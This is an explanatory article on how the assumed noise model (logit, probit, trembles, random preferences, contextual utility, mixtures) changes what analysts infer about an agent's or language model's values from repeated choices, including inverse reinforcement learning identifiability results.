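# How the assumed noise model changes conclusions about what a trained model values

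## Why inferring values from choices needs an assumption about error

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent values more. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers estimate these functions by offering an agent pairs of options, recording its choices and finding the numbers that best account for them. But people and language models often answer the same question differently when asked again, and no fixed ranking produces both answers. The analyst therefore has to add a noise model, an assumption about how the agent's values and error together produce the probability of each choice. The same choices can lead to different conclusions about what the agent values, depending on the noise model.

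Suppose an agent chooses between options A and B so many times that sampling error is negligible, and it picks A 70% of the time. The analyst still has to decide how to interpret the 30% of choices that went to B.

| Noise model | Where the B answers come from | What the analyst concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, precision λ = 1 | The chance of picking A rises with the utility gap along the logistic curve | The gap is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 |
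| Probit, error variance 1 | The agent perceives the gap with a normally distributed error | The gap is 0.52 |
| Constant error rate of 30% | The agent gives the wrong answer three times in ten, whatever the options | The agent prefers A, by an unknown amount |
| Random preferences | The agent draws a preference afresh each time and follows it without error | The agent prefers A on 70% of occasions and B on 30% |

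The difference between 0.85 and 0.52 is partly due to units, since the logistic error has a standard deviation of about 1.81 and the normal error here has one of 1. But the two models also imply different ratios between gaps, which no change of units can reconcile. If the same agent picks C over D 99% of the time, an analyst who assumes logit infers a gap of 4.60, or 5.4 times the gap between A and B. An analyst who assumes probit infers a gap of 2.33, or 4.4 times. The second pair does rule out a constant error rate of 30%, so richer data can eliminate some noise models.

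The precision λ, which measures how sharply choices respond to utility differences, was itself freely set to 1. The 70% figure determines only the product of precision and the utility gap, so with λ = 2 the gap would be 0.42.

### Utility, and what it means for a trained model to value something

If an agent can rank every pair of options and its rankings contain no cycles, some utility function u represents them, with u(x) greater than u(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. Any transformation of u that keeps the order represents the same rankings equally well. Perfectly consistent choices between certain outcomes therefore show which options the agent prefers, but not how strongly it prefers them.

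One way to measure the sizes of differences in utility is to offer gambles. In their 1944 book on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, Moscati's history of the first experiments, gives the example of someone who is indifferent between $600 for sure and a gamble that pays $500 with probability 0.4 and $1,000 with probability 0.6. If the utility of $500 is set at 0 and that of $1,000 at 1, the utility of $600 must be 0.6.

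How consistently an agent chooses can also indicate how much more it values one option than another. An agent that picks A over B 99% of the time presumably sees a bigger gap in value than one that picks A 55% of the time, and a noise model converts those percentages into gaps. When an analyst fits utilities to choice frequencies alone, the sizes of the gaps come from the noise model.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took this second route with language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowed only "A" or "B" as the answer, and fitted utilities assuming normally distributed noise. In this sense, a trained model values something if the utility function that best accounts for its choices gives that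 thing a high number. This does not imply that the model has inner experience. Mazeika and colleagues also argue that coherent fitted utilities show a value system emerging in the model, but the noise model affects the fitted numbers whether or not they are right.

### Reward and inverse reinforcement learning

Many choices come in sequences, where one action changes which options the agent meets next. Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount rate that gives later gains less weight. Utility attached to states or actions is called reward, and a policy specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much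 reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), an early formal treatment, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Even then the reward was ambiguous, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. The paper's algorithms chose among the candidates with a heuristic, favouring rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin.

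People make mistakes, so many later algorithms assume a noisy version of optimality. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls the assumed link from reward to policy a "behavioural model" and lists three standard ones: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy. Boltzmann rationality makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(λ × Q), where Q is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. This is the logit model with Q in place of utility. Maximal causal entropy assumes an agent that seeks reward and also gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour random.

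An algorithm infers a reward by inverting the assumed link between reward and choice. If an agent in some state takes one action 70% of the time and its only alternative 30% of the time, Boltzmann rationality with λ = 1 gives a gap in Q of 0.85. The algorithm must then divide that gap between reward now and reward later, so a mistake about noise in one state can distort the inferred reward in others. As Skalse and Abate point out, someone who wants a machine to imitate an expert can accept a wrong reward as long as the imitation works, but someone who wants to know what the expert values needs the reward itself to be right.

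What counts as an error also depends on the rest of the behavioural model. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example. An agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (+30). At either of the first two steps, it can instead go home for a reward of 0. It discounts hyperbolically, dividing any reward t steps ahead by 1 + t. Before buying, it values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = +1, so it buys. One step later, it values the rest of the plan at −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home. Both moves follow its discounting rule exactly. An analyst who knows the rewards but assumes the usual exponential discounting, in which weight shrinks by a constant factor per step, has to classify one of the moves as an error, because buying and then going home is never the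 best plan under that assumption.

### How a language model turns scores into an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(logit of i / τ) / sum over all tokens j of exp(logit of j / τ)

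A program then draws the next token at random with those probabilities. The user or developer sets τ, the sampling temperature.

In a language model version of the worked case, the prompt describes two options and asks for one letter, and the logit of "A" exceeds the logit of "B" by 0.85. Ignoring the small probability of other tokens, the model answers A 70% of the time at τ = 1, 84% at τ = 0.5, and 60% at τ = 2. As τ approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, and the frequencies no longer indicate how large the logit gap was.

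Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, describe how softmax sampling corresponds to economists' models of choice. Sampling from the softmax gives the same probabilities as adding an independent random error to every logit and choosing the token with the largest total, provided the errors follow the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) scaled by τ. This is exactly a logit model with precision 1/τ. For one-token answers, the analyst therefore knows the noise in the sampling step, which no analyst knows for a human subject. If the model's weights are public, the analyst can also read the logits directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers.

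A logit is a score for a letter in a particular prompt, so treating it as a measure of value requires further assumptions. Buchanan and Foster assume that a logit equals value times a constant, plus a term common to every token in the prompt, and that the constant is the same across prompts. If the gap between the two options' logits changes when the options swap places, the variation comes from something other than sampling, and the softmax formula does not account for it. Buchanan and Foster found in their tests that the order of a model's preferences was fairly stable when the presentation changed, but the strength of those preferences was much less so.

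They also required a single token as the answer. If a model reasons at length first, it samples each token at random, so the probability of its final letter is an average over possible lines of reasoning. This average need not follow a logistic curve in any utility.

### Order, intensity and comparison between agents

A wrong noise model damages some conclusions more than others, so it helps to separate conclusions about order (which option the agent prefers), intensity (how strongly it prefers it) and how two agents compare.

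In the worked case, order looks safe. Logit, probit and a constant error rate all lead to the conclusion that the agent prefers A, and only random preferences deny that there is a single order to find. What the three have in common is an assumption that error is no likelier to favour one side than the other. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show what can happen without it. Suppose that on seven occasions in ten A seems better by 1 unit, and on the other three B seems better by 3 units. The agent picks A 70% of the time, but the average difference is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, in favour of B. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that lopsided distributions of this sort arise naturally in some models that economists use. Their general point is severe: from choices alone, with no assumption about the distribution of noise, an analyst can learn nothing about preferences. (Data on how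 long each choice took can sometimes fill the gap.)

Inferring the intensity of preferences takes a stronger assumption about error than inferring their order. The ratio between the two utility gaps was 5.4 under logit and 4.4 under probit, even though the two curves are similar. Exchange rates, meaning how many units of one good a fitted utility function treats as equal to one unit of another, also depend on the assumed noise, but some depend on it less than others. If the analyst varies the amounts until the agent splits its choices evenly, the rate can be read off by assuming only that the noise is symmetric. If the analyst instead computes the rate from utilities fitted to lopsided choices between other options, the result depends on the shape of the whole curve.

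Comparing agents adds another unknown, because they may differ in precision. If a second agent picks A over B 90% of the time, its product of precision and gap is 2.20, compared with 0.85 for the first. The second agent may care 2.6 times as much about the difference, or it may have the same values and make fewer errors.

Even equal precision does not make agents comparable. Wilcox (2007), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, considers two people, Anne and Bob, and an analyst who estimates that Anne is more risk averse, meaning that she gives up more expected money to avoid a gamble. Under the usual noise models, Anne may still choose the safe option less often than Bob. Suppose each chooses between 100 for sure and an even chance of 50 or 150, and that Bob's utility for an amount z is 2√z and Anne's is −1/z. Both are standard forms, and Anne's is far more risk averse. The utility of the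 safe option exceeds the expected utility of the gamble by 0.68 for Bob and 0.003 for Anne. With logit noise and λ = 1 for both, Bob takes the sure 100 about 66% of the time and Anne barely more than half the time.

The problem is that expected-utility theory leaves the units of each person's utility arbitrary, but when the amount of noise is fixed, those units affect the model's predictions. Wilcox proposes making the noise proportional to the range of utilities among the available outcomes. Dividing each person's utility gap by that range gives 0.25 for Anne and 0.07 for Bob, which restores the expected order.

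### Why economists met the problem first

Psychologists noticed before economists did that people's judgments fluctuate. Moscati recounts that in the 1920s Louis Leon Thurstone asked people to compare pairs of stimuli, such as two lights, more than once. Their judgments varied, and he ranked the lights by how often people called each one brighter. In 1949 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee applied the idea to money. They had ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen repeatedly accept or refuse small gambles on poker dice. If a person accepted a gamble about half the time, they treated that person as indifferent to it.

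Real money mattered to the design because Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis had objected that an earlier experiment of Thurstone's relied on answers about imaginary goods, which they considered conjecture. Their objection applies at least as strongly to asking a language model about goods such as a pet parrot.

Economists mostly ignored fluctuations in people's choices until the 1970s, when experimental evidence against expected-utility theory accumulated. The fluctuations then became important, because a choice that contradicts the theory may reveal a different kind of preference or may be a slip. Slips were plausibly common, since *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) reports that the rate at which people switch their answer when they face the same pair of gambles twice is often 15% to 30%.

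In 1994 two teams asked which theory of risky choice fits people best and made different assumptions about error. David Harless and Colin Camerer assumed a constant chance of a mistake on every question. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, assumed normally distributed noise in the comparison between options. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, then fitted both assumptions to the choices of the same 80 people, and each assumption fitted many of them better than the other did. Carbone and Hey suggested that the best noise model for a person depends on the theory of preference it is paired with, and vice versa.

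Evidence on how much a wrong noise model matters comes from four kinds of work. Theorems cover every possible data set, but only for idealised agents. In tests where the true reward is known, researchers can measure the error in what they infer. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong behavioural model can produce large errors in the inferred reward and that these errors shrink as the behavioural model improves. Laboratory experiments study real people, whose true utilities are unknown. Researchers can repeat measurements on language models almost without limit and can sometimes read the logits directly, but the true values are usually unknown there too. Buchanan and Foster partly avoided this problem by fine-tuning a model towards risk attitudes they had fixed in advance, which they could then check their estimates against.

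## The main noise models and what each one predicts

A noise model determines the size of a utility gap, and it also restricts how the choice probabilities for different pairs can relate to each other and how they can change when the analyst adds an option or raises the stakes. An analyst can check these restrictions without knowing the agent's true values, and so can use data to rule out some noise models before drawing conclusions about what the agent wants. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, treats noise models as hypotheses about behaviour that researchers can often test in their own right.

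Below, u(A) is the utility of option A, and P(A, B) is the probability that the agent picks A when choosing between A and B.

### Logit

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the logit rule in 1959 from an assumption about choice frequencies that does not mention error. He assumed that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are available. An agent that picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks must still do so when juice is also available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

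Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, shows how the formula follows. Take any option z as a benchmark and let w(A) be the odds of choosing A against z. If every option has some positive probability, Luce's assumption makes the odds of A against B equal to w(A)/w(B) in every set of options. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, each option's probability is its weight divided by the total weight. Writing the weights as exp(λu) gives

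P(A from a set) = exp(λu(A)) / sum over all options j in the set of exp(λu(j))

For two options this reduces to P(A, B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[u(A) − u(B)])).

In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden connected the same formula to errors in utility. He recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to make such models usable with real data. In this version, as in softmax sampling, each option's score is λu plus an independent Gumbel error, and the agent picks the option with the highest score. The probability that a Gumbel error falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)), and the formula can be derived from this in four steps.

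1. Suppose A's error happens to be x. Then A beats B if B's error is below x + λu(A) − λu(B). The probability of this is exp(−r(B) × exp(−x)), where r(B) = exp(λ[u(B) − u(A)]).
2. Because the errors are independent, the probability that A beats all its rivals is the product of such terms. It equals exp(−R × exp(−x)), where R is the sum of r over the rivals.
3. The density of A's error at x is exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)). Multiplying this by the result of step 2 gives exp(−x) × exp(−(1 + R) × exp(−x)).
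4. Integrating over all x, with the substitution t = exp(−x), gives the integral of exp(−(1 + R)t) from zero to infinity, which is 1/(1 + R). Multiplying top and bottom by exp(λu(A)) turns this into the logit formula.

The main attraction of the Gumbel distribution is that it gives the integral a simple answer, but the choice is less arbitrary than it looks. Heckman notes that McFadden also proved a converse, that Luce's assumption implies Gumbel errors given a further technical condition.

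An analyst can test the logit model even when a questionnaire offers only pairs, because the model predicts that the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. The lecture slides *Random Utility Models 2* present this as the product rule. If the agent picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, the odds are 2.33 and 9. The model then predicts odds of 21 for A over C, so the agent should pick A about 95.5% of the time.

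The best-known difficulty with larger option sets is McFadden's example of the red bus and the blue bus. A commuter choosing between a car and one bus takes the car half the time, whether the bus is red or blue. If all three are available, the logit model predicts that the commuter will take each a third of the time. A commuter who does not care about colour would more plausibly take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. Heckman traces the problem to the assumption of independent errors. The errors for the two buses are not independent, because whatever makes the red bus look attractive on a given morning makes the blue bus look attractive too.

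### Probit, and how far it departs from logit

Thurstone's model, from 1927, has normally distributed errors, a natural assumption if many small influences add up to the total error. In the simplest case the errors are independent and equally large for every option, and

P(A, B) = Φ([u(A) − u(B)] / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. The table shows the gap that each model infers from the same observed share, with λ and σ both set to 1.

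| Share choosing A | Gap under logit | Gap under probit | Logit gap ÷ probit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 | 2.24 |

The last column is nearly constant up to about 70%, so in that range the models differ almost only in their units. Above that, it climbs because the normal distribution has thinner tails than the logistic. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the logit gap but less than 0.8 to the probit gap.

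The two models give the same ranking of the options and of the gaps between them. They differ on how much larger one gap is than another, and the difference grows as the choice shares move further apart. For shares of 70% and 99%, the larger gap is 5.4 times the smaller under one model and 4.4 times under the other. For 60% and 99.9%, the ratios are 17 and 12. If the agent picks A every time, both models imply an infinite gap from that pair alone, so a finite estimate requires data from other pairs or a further assumption.

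Telling logit and probit apart takes a lot of data. Under probit, the gaps add up, but the product rule for odds doesn't hold. If the shares for the inner pairs are 70% and 90%, probit predicts a share of 96.5% for the outer pair, and logit predicts 95.5%. An analyst needs about 1,700 repetitions of the outer pair to separate those figures by two standard errors, even if the other two probabilities are known exactly. Few experiments on people repeat a question that often, but a language model can answer it that many times.

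### What all Fechner models have in common

Logit and equal-variance probit are both Fechner models, in which the choice probability depends only on the utility difference:

P(A, B) = F(u(A) − u(B)), with F(x) + F(−x) = 1

*Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness* (Ryan, 2017) defines the class by requiring only that F never decreases. Ryan calls the representation strict if A has at least as much utility as B exactly when the agent is at least as likely to choose A as B. Without strictness, F could be flat around zero, in which case the agent would split its choices evenly between some options that differ in utility.

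Work on learning from human comparisons often uses the same form. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses a general F, with the Bradley-Terry model (logistic F) and the Thurstone-Mosteller model (normal F) as special cases. An answer contradicts the true utilities with probability F(−|gap|), which for a continuous F approaches one half as the options get closer in utility.

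All strict Fechner models share a signature that an analyst can check without choosing a curve. Suppose the agent picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. Neither gap is negative, and the gap between A and C is their sum, so it is at least as large as either. P(A, C) must therefore be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities. This is strong stochastic transitivity. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, compare it with two less demanding conditions, using P(A, B) = 0.6 and P(B, C) = 0.8:

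- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A, C) to be at least 0.5.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to exceed 0.6.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least 0.8.

Amos Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that strong transitivity is equivalent to a version of independence for pairs (cited in Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006, *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*). Under this condition, if people choose A over C more often than they choose B over C, they must choose A over any other option at least as often as they choose B over it. People's choices often violate this condition, and one clear violation rules out logit, equal-variance probit and every other strict Fechner model.

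Violating strong transitivity can be reasonable. In an example that He and Natenzon recount from the statistician Leonard Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper then offers a second bicycle with small improvements, such as a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still hesitates over the pony. If the child always picks the better bicycle over the plain one, strong transitivity requires the child to always pick it over the pony too. In a Fechner model, the child can be certain about the bicycles only if their utilities differ greatly, but the more natural explanation is that two bicycles are easy to compare.

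### When some options are noisier than others

Thurstone's general model allows for this, because each option can have its own error variance. With independent errors,

P(A, B) = Φ([u(A) − u(B)] / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Suppose three options, A, B and C, have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and error standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The agent picks A over B with probability Φ(0.5/0.141) = 0.9998, B over C with probability Φ(0.5/10) = 0.52, and A over C with probability Φ(1/10) = 0.54. Strong transitivity fails because it requires the probability of picking A over C to be at least 0.9998. Moderate transitivity holds because it requires only 0.52.

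An analyst who assumes equal variances would convert the shares for A over B and B over C into gaps of 3.54 and 0.05, and conclude that the first difference matters about 70 times as much to the agent as the second, when the two are equal. The analyst would still rank the options correctly, because each noise term is symmetric around zero. The analyst could detect the mistake by checking A against C. Under equal variances that gap should be 3.59, the sum of the other two, but the observed share of 54% implies 0.10.

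He and Natenzon study a general class that covers models of this type, including versions with correlated errors. The class contains every model in which the choice probability depends on the utility gap divided by a distance-like measure of how different the two options are. They prove that choice probabilities fit some model in this class if and only if they satisfy moderate transitivity. With five options, moderate transitivity permits fewer than one in 17 of the orderings of the pairwise probabilities that weak transitivity permits.

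Separate variances also mean an analyst needs more data. Once the zero and unit of the scale are fixed, a model of n options has 2n − 2 free parameters, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities to fit them to. With three options there are four parameters and three probabilities, so different sets of utilities can fit equally well. The probabilities outnumber the parameters only when there are five or more options.

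### Trembles

The usual formula for Harless and Camerer's constant error rate gives the agent a probability ω of choosing at random, because of a lapse of attention or a slip of the hand:

P(A, B) = (1 − ω) × P*(A, B) + ω/2

Here P* is the choice probability without trembles. If the agent follows a fixed ranking except when it trembles, P* is 1 or 0, and the agent chooses the better option in any pair with probability 1 − ω/2. The constant 30% error rate in the earlier worked case corresponds to ω = 0.6. This fixed-ranking case is a Fechner model whose curve is a step function, and it satisfies strong transitivity because the probability of choosing the better option is the same for every pair.

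Trembles can also be combined with another noise model, and then they matter most for lopsided choices. If the true model is logit with a 2% tremble, a gap of 0.85 produces a share of 69.6% instead of 70%. An analyst who ignores the tremble infers a gap of 0.83, which is close. A gap of 6.91 produces 98.9% instead of 99.9%, and the analyst infers 4.50, which is about a third too small.

Economists often add trembles to account for choices in which one option dominates another, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. For example, a gamble dominates another with the same chances and a slightly lower prize. When the utility gap is tiny, a continuous Fechner curve predicts that the agent will pick the worse gamble almost half the time, but people rarely do so when the comparison is easy. Wilcox drops the curve for such pairs and gives the dominated option a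 probability of ω/2.

### Random preferences

Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* describes the version of random preferences that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed in 1995. Each person has a set of preference orderings and a probability of drawing each one, so the probability of choosing A over B, P(A, B), is the probability of drawing an ordering that ranks A above B. Wilcox pictures the agent drawing a utility function from an urn, with replacement, before each choice.

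Logit and probit also fit this description when there is a single list of options. An agent that adds fresh errors to its utilities and picks the highest total is following a freshly drawn ranking. Choice frequencies alone cannot show whether those rankings reflect mistakes or real changes of mind. The random preference model becomes a distinct hypothesis once the analyst restricts the set of possible rankings, usually to those from utility functions that satisfy expected-utility theory and prefer more money to less. The agent then never picks a dominated gamble, because no function in the set favours it. This is too strict for real data, and Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, got their best fit by adding a tremble, a small probability of choosing at random.

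The restriction also changes the predicted choice rates when options get closer in utility. Let S be a safe gamble, R a risky one, and M a coin flip between S and R. By expected-utility theory, the utility of M lies exactly halfway between those of S and R. Suppose the agent picks S over R 90% of the time. Under logit, that rate implies a utility gap of 2.20 between S and R, so the gap between S and M is 1.10 and the agent should pick S over M only 75% of the time. Under random preferences, the agent should still pick S over M 90% of the time, because every utility function that ranks S above R also ranks S above M.

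If all three gambles are offered at once, an agent with random preferences never picks M (ties aside), because M cannot have the highest expected utility. Under logit, an agent for whom S and R are equally good picks M a third of the time. Wilcox credits Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak with observing in 1963 that some choices that seem to contradict expected-utility theory are impossible under one noise model and predictable under another.

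### Contextual utility

Contextual utility is the model that Wilcox proposed to make people like Anne and Bob comparable. For a safe gamble S and a risky gamble R, with EU for expected utility,

P(S, R) = F(λ × [EU(S) − EU(R)] / [u(best outcome) − u(worst outcome)])

He took the idea of dividing by the range from perception experiments, in which listeners confuse the same two tones more often when the experiment covers a wider range of tones.

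*Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance* (Bruner, 2008) points out that Fechner models imply fewer errors when payoffs rise, while contextual utility does not. Multiplying every amount in Bob's choice between a sure 100 and an even chance of 50 or 150 by 100 raises his utility gap from 0.68 to 6.8. Under logit with λ = 1, his probability of taking the sure amount rises from 66% to 99.9%. Under contextual utility, it stays the same because the range of utilities grows by the same factor as the gap.

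When the best and worst outcomes stay the same across choices, contextual utility divides by a constant range, so it is a Fechner model and satisfies strong transitivity. When the range varies, only moderate transitivity is guaranteed. Wilcox gives an example with an agent that cares only about expected value. Gamble C has an expected value of 162 and outcomes from 0 to 200, D has an expected value of 160 and outcomes from 100 to 300, and E has an expected value of 150 and outcomes from 100 to 400. The model divides the gap in expected value by the range of outcomes across the pair. With a logistic curve and λ = 30, the agent chooses C over D with probability 55% (2/300), D over E with probability 73% (10/300), and C over E with probability 71% (12/400). This narrowly violates strong transitivity, which requires the probability of choosing C over E to be at least 73%.

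The formula works for gambles but not for choices between certain outcomes. With two certain outcomes, the gap equals the range, so the formula gives every pair the same choice probability, however unequal the options are. Wilcox excludes pairs in which one option dominates the other, including choices between two sums of money. Someone who asks a language model to compare two certain states of the world would need another measure of range.

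### Mixtures of orderings

Choice data often pool many agents. If a share w_k of them are of type k, the pooled probability is

P(A, B) = sum over types k of w_k × P_k(A, B)

*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) describes the users of a language model as a population of different types. Each type has its own reward function and chooses between responses by a logit rule, and the population's preference is the average over types. Cai and Zheng point out that no single reward function can capture the full diversity of such preferences.

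Pooling choices across types of agents can mislead even when no two types rank the options in opposite orders. If half the agents have a gap of 4.60 in favor of A and half have no preference, the pooled share for A is 74.5%. An analyst who fits a logit model to the pooled choices infers a gap of 1.07, although the average gap is 2.30.

When a population contains types that rank the options differently, it may have no consistent collective ranking. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) uses a classic case in which three equal groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B and never make errors. Two thirds of the population prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, which violates even weak transitivity. Each option wins equally often overall, so a logit fit gives all three the same utility, and the analyst would report indifference even though everyone has definite preferences.

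Milder disagreement produces the same pattern as unequal noise. In a snack experiment that Si analyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Strong transitivity fails because the last share is lower than the first. This may be because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but Si shows that a population that makes no errors can also produce exactly these shares if 58% rank KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 39% rank fruit snacks first, and 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last.

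Mixtures cannot produce every pattern of choice shares. Anyone with a fixed ranking who puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B. If 90% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, then at most 20% can prefer C to A, so a 60% share for C over A is impossible. Si proves that this pattern remains impossible when each member of the population chooses with Fechner noise. The pattern also violates moderate transitivity, so Thurstone's model and contextual utility cannot produce it either. A researcher who finds such shares needs a model in which the difficulty of comparison varies more freely from pair to pair.

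Asking the same question repeatedly can distinguish a mixture of agents with different rankings from noise within each agent. Suppose 70% of answers favour A. Agents with fixed rankings would each give the same answer when asked again, but if every agent independently picks A with 70% probability each time, two answers from the same agent would agree only 58% of the time. A single trained model could also behave like a mixture if different prompts bring out different rankings. Repeating one prompt would then miss most of the variation.

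The table compares the models on the signatures above. "Independence" is Luce's requirement that adding options doesn't change the odds between the existing ones. The column on dominated options covers cases where the dominated option is only slightly worse than its rival.

| Model | Assumption about error | Independence | Stochastic transitivity | Choice of a dominated option | Fewer errors as the gap grows? |
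|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Independent Gumbel errors, equally large for all options | Yes | Strong | Almost half the time | Yes |
| Probit, equal variances | Independent normal errors, equally large for all options | No | Strong | Almost half the time | Yes, faster than logit for large gaps |
| Other strict Fechner models | Any continuous curve that rises with the utility gap | Covers pairs only | Strong | Almost half the time | Yes |
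| Thurstone, unequal variances | Independent normal errors, with a separate variance for each option | No | Moderate | Almost half the time | Yes, but noisier pairs need larger gaps |
| Fixed ranking with tremble | Probability ω of choosing at random | No | Strong | ω/2 | No |
| Random preferences | A new ordering for each choice | Not in general | Can break even weak | Never | No, it depends on how many orderings agree |
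| Contextual utility | Noise proportional to the range of outcome utilities | Covers pairs only | Strong within one range, moderate across ranges | ω/2, from an added tremble | Yes, relative to the range |
| Mixture of fixed orderings | None within an agent, but agents differ | Not in general | Can break even weak | Never, if all orderings respect dominance | No, it depends on how many agents agree |

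## What theorems say about a wrong rationality assumption

Even when an analyst cannot tell which noise model is right, proofs can show whether some wrong assumptions would matter. Most of these proofs cover the case where the analyst has unlimited data but assumes a different noise model from the one that generated the choices. They show whether the inferred values still agree with the true ones.

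### Why a constant error in λ is harmless

Suppose an agent follows the logit model with a true precision of λ₀, and the analyst assumes λ₁. The log of the odds of choosing A over B is λ₀ × [u(A) − u(B)]. The analyst divides this by λ₁, so

inferred gap = (λ₀/λ₁) × true gap

Assuming the wrong λ multiplies every utility gap by the same positive factor. If three options have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, the true λ is 2 and the analyst assumes 0.5, the analyst infers utilities of 0, 4 and 12. These rank the options, and any gambles over them, correctly. Exchange rates are also right because they are ratios. The agent's choices depend only on the product of λ and utility, so the analyst will predict future choices correctly, and no amount of choice data could expose the mistake.

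The argument carries over to sequential tasks, where Q replaces utility:

1. If every reward doubles, the best action in each state is still the best, so every Q doubles. The same holds for any positive factor.
2. An agent with reward R and precision λ₀ therefore behaves exactly like an agent with reward (λ₀/λ₁) × R and precision λ₁.
3. The expected total reward of every policy changes by that factor as well, so the order of the policies stays the same.

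### Which other mistakes are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies which wrong behavioural models still lead an analyst to a reward function equivalent to the true one. It treats a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Let f be the model the analyst assumes and g the model that generated the behaviour. If the true reward is R, the analyst sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R′ with f(R′) = g(R). The assumed model f is robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R, whatever R is. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that the analyst would recover a reward equivalent to R if f were correct, and that f can produce every policy that g produces, so the analyst never sees behaviour that f rules out.

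Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy can't be attained and someone has to choose between imperfect ones.

They prove that two reward functions order all policies in the same way exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

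- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount rate. This moves reward earlier or later along a path without changing which path is best.
- Redistribution between outcomes. If an action can lead to several next states, raise the reward for reaching some of them and lower it for others, so that the action's expected reward stays the same.

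Potential shaping and redistribution do not affect the choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent, and scaling its rewards has the same effect as changing λ. So, on the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong λ. The true λ can differ between agents with different reward functions, but it must be the same in every state for any one agent.

The excluded mistakes include a wrong link function. The earlier choice shares of 70% and 99% imply gaps of 0.52 and 2.33 under probit, and 0.85 and 4.60 under logit. If the noise is really probit, the agent would rather get its way on five 70% questions than on one 99% question, because the five gaps total 2.62 against 2.33. An analyst who assumes logit would conclude the opposite, because the five gaps then total 4.24 against 4.60.

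The Boltzmann model does better on the weaker standard. An analyst who assumes it will find the optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the optimal ones most often. Probit noise, logit with trembles, and a λ that varies between states all meet this condition. A hyperbolic discounter who buys a gym membership and then doesn't use it does not meet the condition, and neither does the agent in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' example, whose lopsided errors lead it to pick the worse option 70% of the time.

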